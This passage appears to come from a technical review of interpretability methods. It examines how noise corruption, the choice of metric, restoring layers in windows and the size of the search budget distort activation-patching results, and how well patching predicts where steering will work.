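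Long answers also make patching slow. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) extends patching to many positions in a chain of reasoning. Each position takes about 30 seconds on one GPU, so 500 would take about four hours. Even when Sankaranarayanan and colleagues scored whole answers, steering every head often worked about as well as steering the chosen ones. A better measure therefore does not guarantee that the choice of site matters.

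### The corruption and the measure can move the peak

Zhang and Nanda compared causal tracing's random noise with replacing the subject's name with a similar one, such as "the Colosseum" in place of "the Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak almost disappeared when names were replaced. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replaced names.

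Noise may distort the result by disrupting more than the fact being tested. On the names task, GPT-2 Small's mover heads, which copy the answer, normally put 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put similar shares on the two names (26% and 21%), while swapping the names kept the usual pattern. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement produced a sharper peak than noise did, so noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak.

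The choice of measure also changed the result. With replaced names, the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Measuring probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. If corruption has already lowered that answer's probability to 0.03, no head can lower it by more than another 0.03.

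Restoring several layers together can also exaggerate a peak. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the same layers' separate effects. The layers may have a joint effect that none has alone, so a peak at layer 16 doesn't mean that layer 16 is responsible by itself.

### The search budget can decide whether a behaviour looks localized

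Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, studied why code models tend to write Python when nobody specifies a language. They looked for components that could shift this preference to Rust, C# or PHP in five base models, giving 15 model-language pairs. They ranked attention heads and MLPs by the effect of removing them, kept the top few, and searched these for a smaller set that shifted the preference more than random sets of the same size.

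When they kept 12 components, they found such a set in one of the 15 combinations. When they kept 40, they found such sets in six combinations, including the first one. Someone who had tried only 12 components would have concluded that the preference is almost never localized.

The prompts mattered even more. Kumar and colleagues subtracted the probability of opening a function in Python from the probability of opening one in the other language, then measured how much this gap changed between paired prompts. It changed by about 1.6 out of a possible 2 when the prompts ended just where the model had to begin a function in a named language. On pairs of real programs it changed by only about 0.01, because the text usually ended where neither opening was likely. The smaller figure therefore reflects where the researchers took the measurement more than the models' behaviour.

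They also steered at the components they had found, in 45 settings that included instruction-tuned models. In nine of the 45, steering changed the most probable next token to the other language. Six of these successes came from the nine settings where the components had beaten random sets, and only three came from the other 36. The paper does not make this comparison, but it shows that localization was some guide to whether steering would work. The settings are not independent, because the same models recur, and most of the successes needed steering strengths that can damage the text. They did not steer at other components, so the results can't show that the located ones were the best sites.

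### What better patching could fix

A defender of localization could fairly blame several of these faults on particular methods. Researchers can replace noise with realistic prompts, compare several measures and budgets, and score whole answers. Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair need not ruin a search, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and remain visible even when later layers hide much of their effect.

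The reply doesn't cover everything, as the table shows.

| Cause | How well established | What better patching could do |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy and target give heads different weights | Certain in the linear example, unmeasured for antonyms and fairness | Nothing, unless one patches on the target |
| Many components share the work | Demonstrated in some models | Find the whole group by patching components together |
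| Later layers compensate | Demonstrated for removed components, conjecture for steering | Reduce the distortion by testing separate paths or fixing the final rescaling |
| Added vectors differ from natural activations | Demonstrated for two combinations of model and task | Little, because patching does not test the added vector |
| The measure covers only one token | Demonstrated, but its share of the problem is unknown | Remove it by scoring whole answers |
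| The corruption, measure or budget changes the ranking | Demonstrated | Reveal it by varying all three |

Even if we correctly identified all fifteen layers in the redundancy example, steering at only one of them would not be enough to change the answer. We would have to steer at many layers or use a stronger vector.

The gap between natural and added activations is easier to narrow by changing the steering. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that moves activations along the curved surface where natural ones lie, instead of in a straight line. This makes steering more like patching, so a patching result should be a better guide to it. But at the sites Shih and colleagues studied, only changes far larger than the natural ones worked, so a method limited to natural activations would probably have failed there.

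A researcher could also test a small amount of steering at each site, similar to the amounts used in Jing and colleagues' study. In the linear example, this would correctly rank $b$ above $a$. It would also make the antonym task unnecessary, because the researcher would already be measuring fairness at every site.
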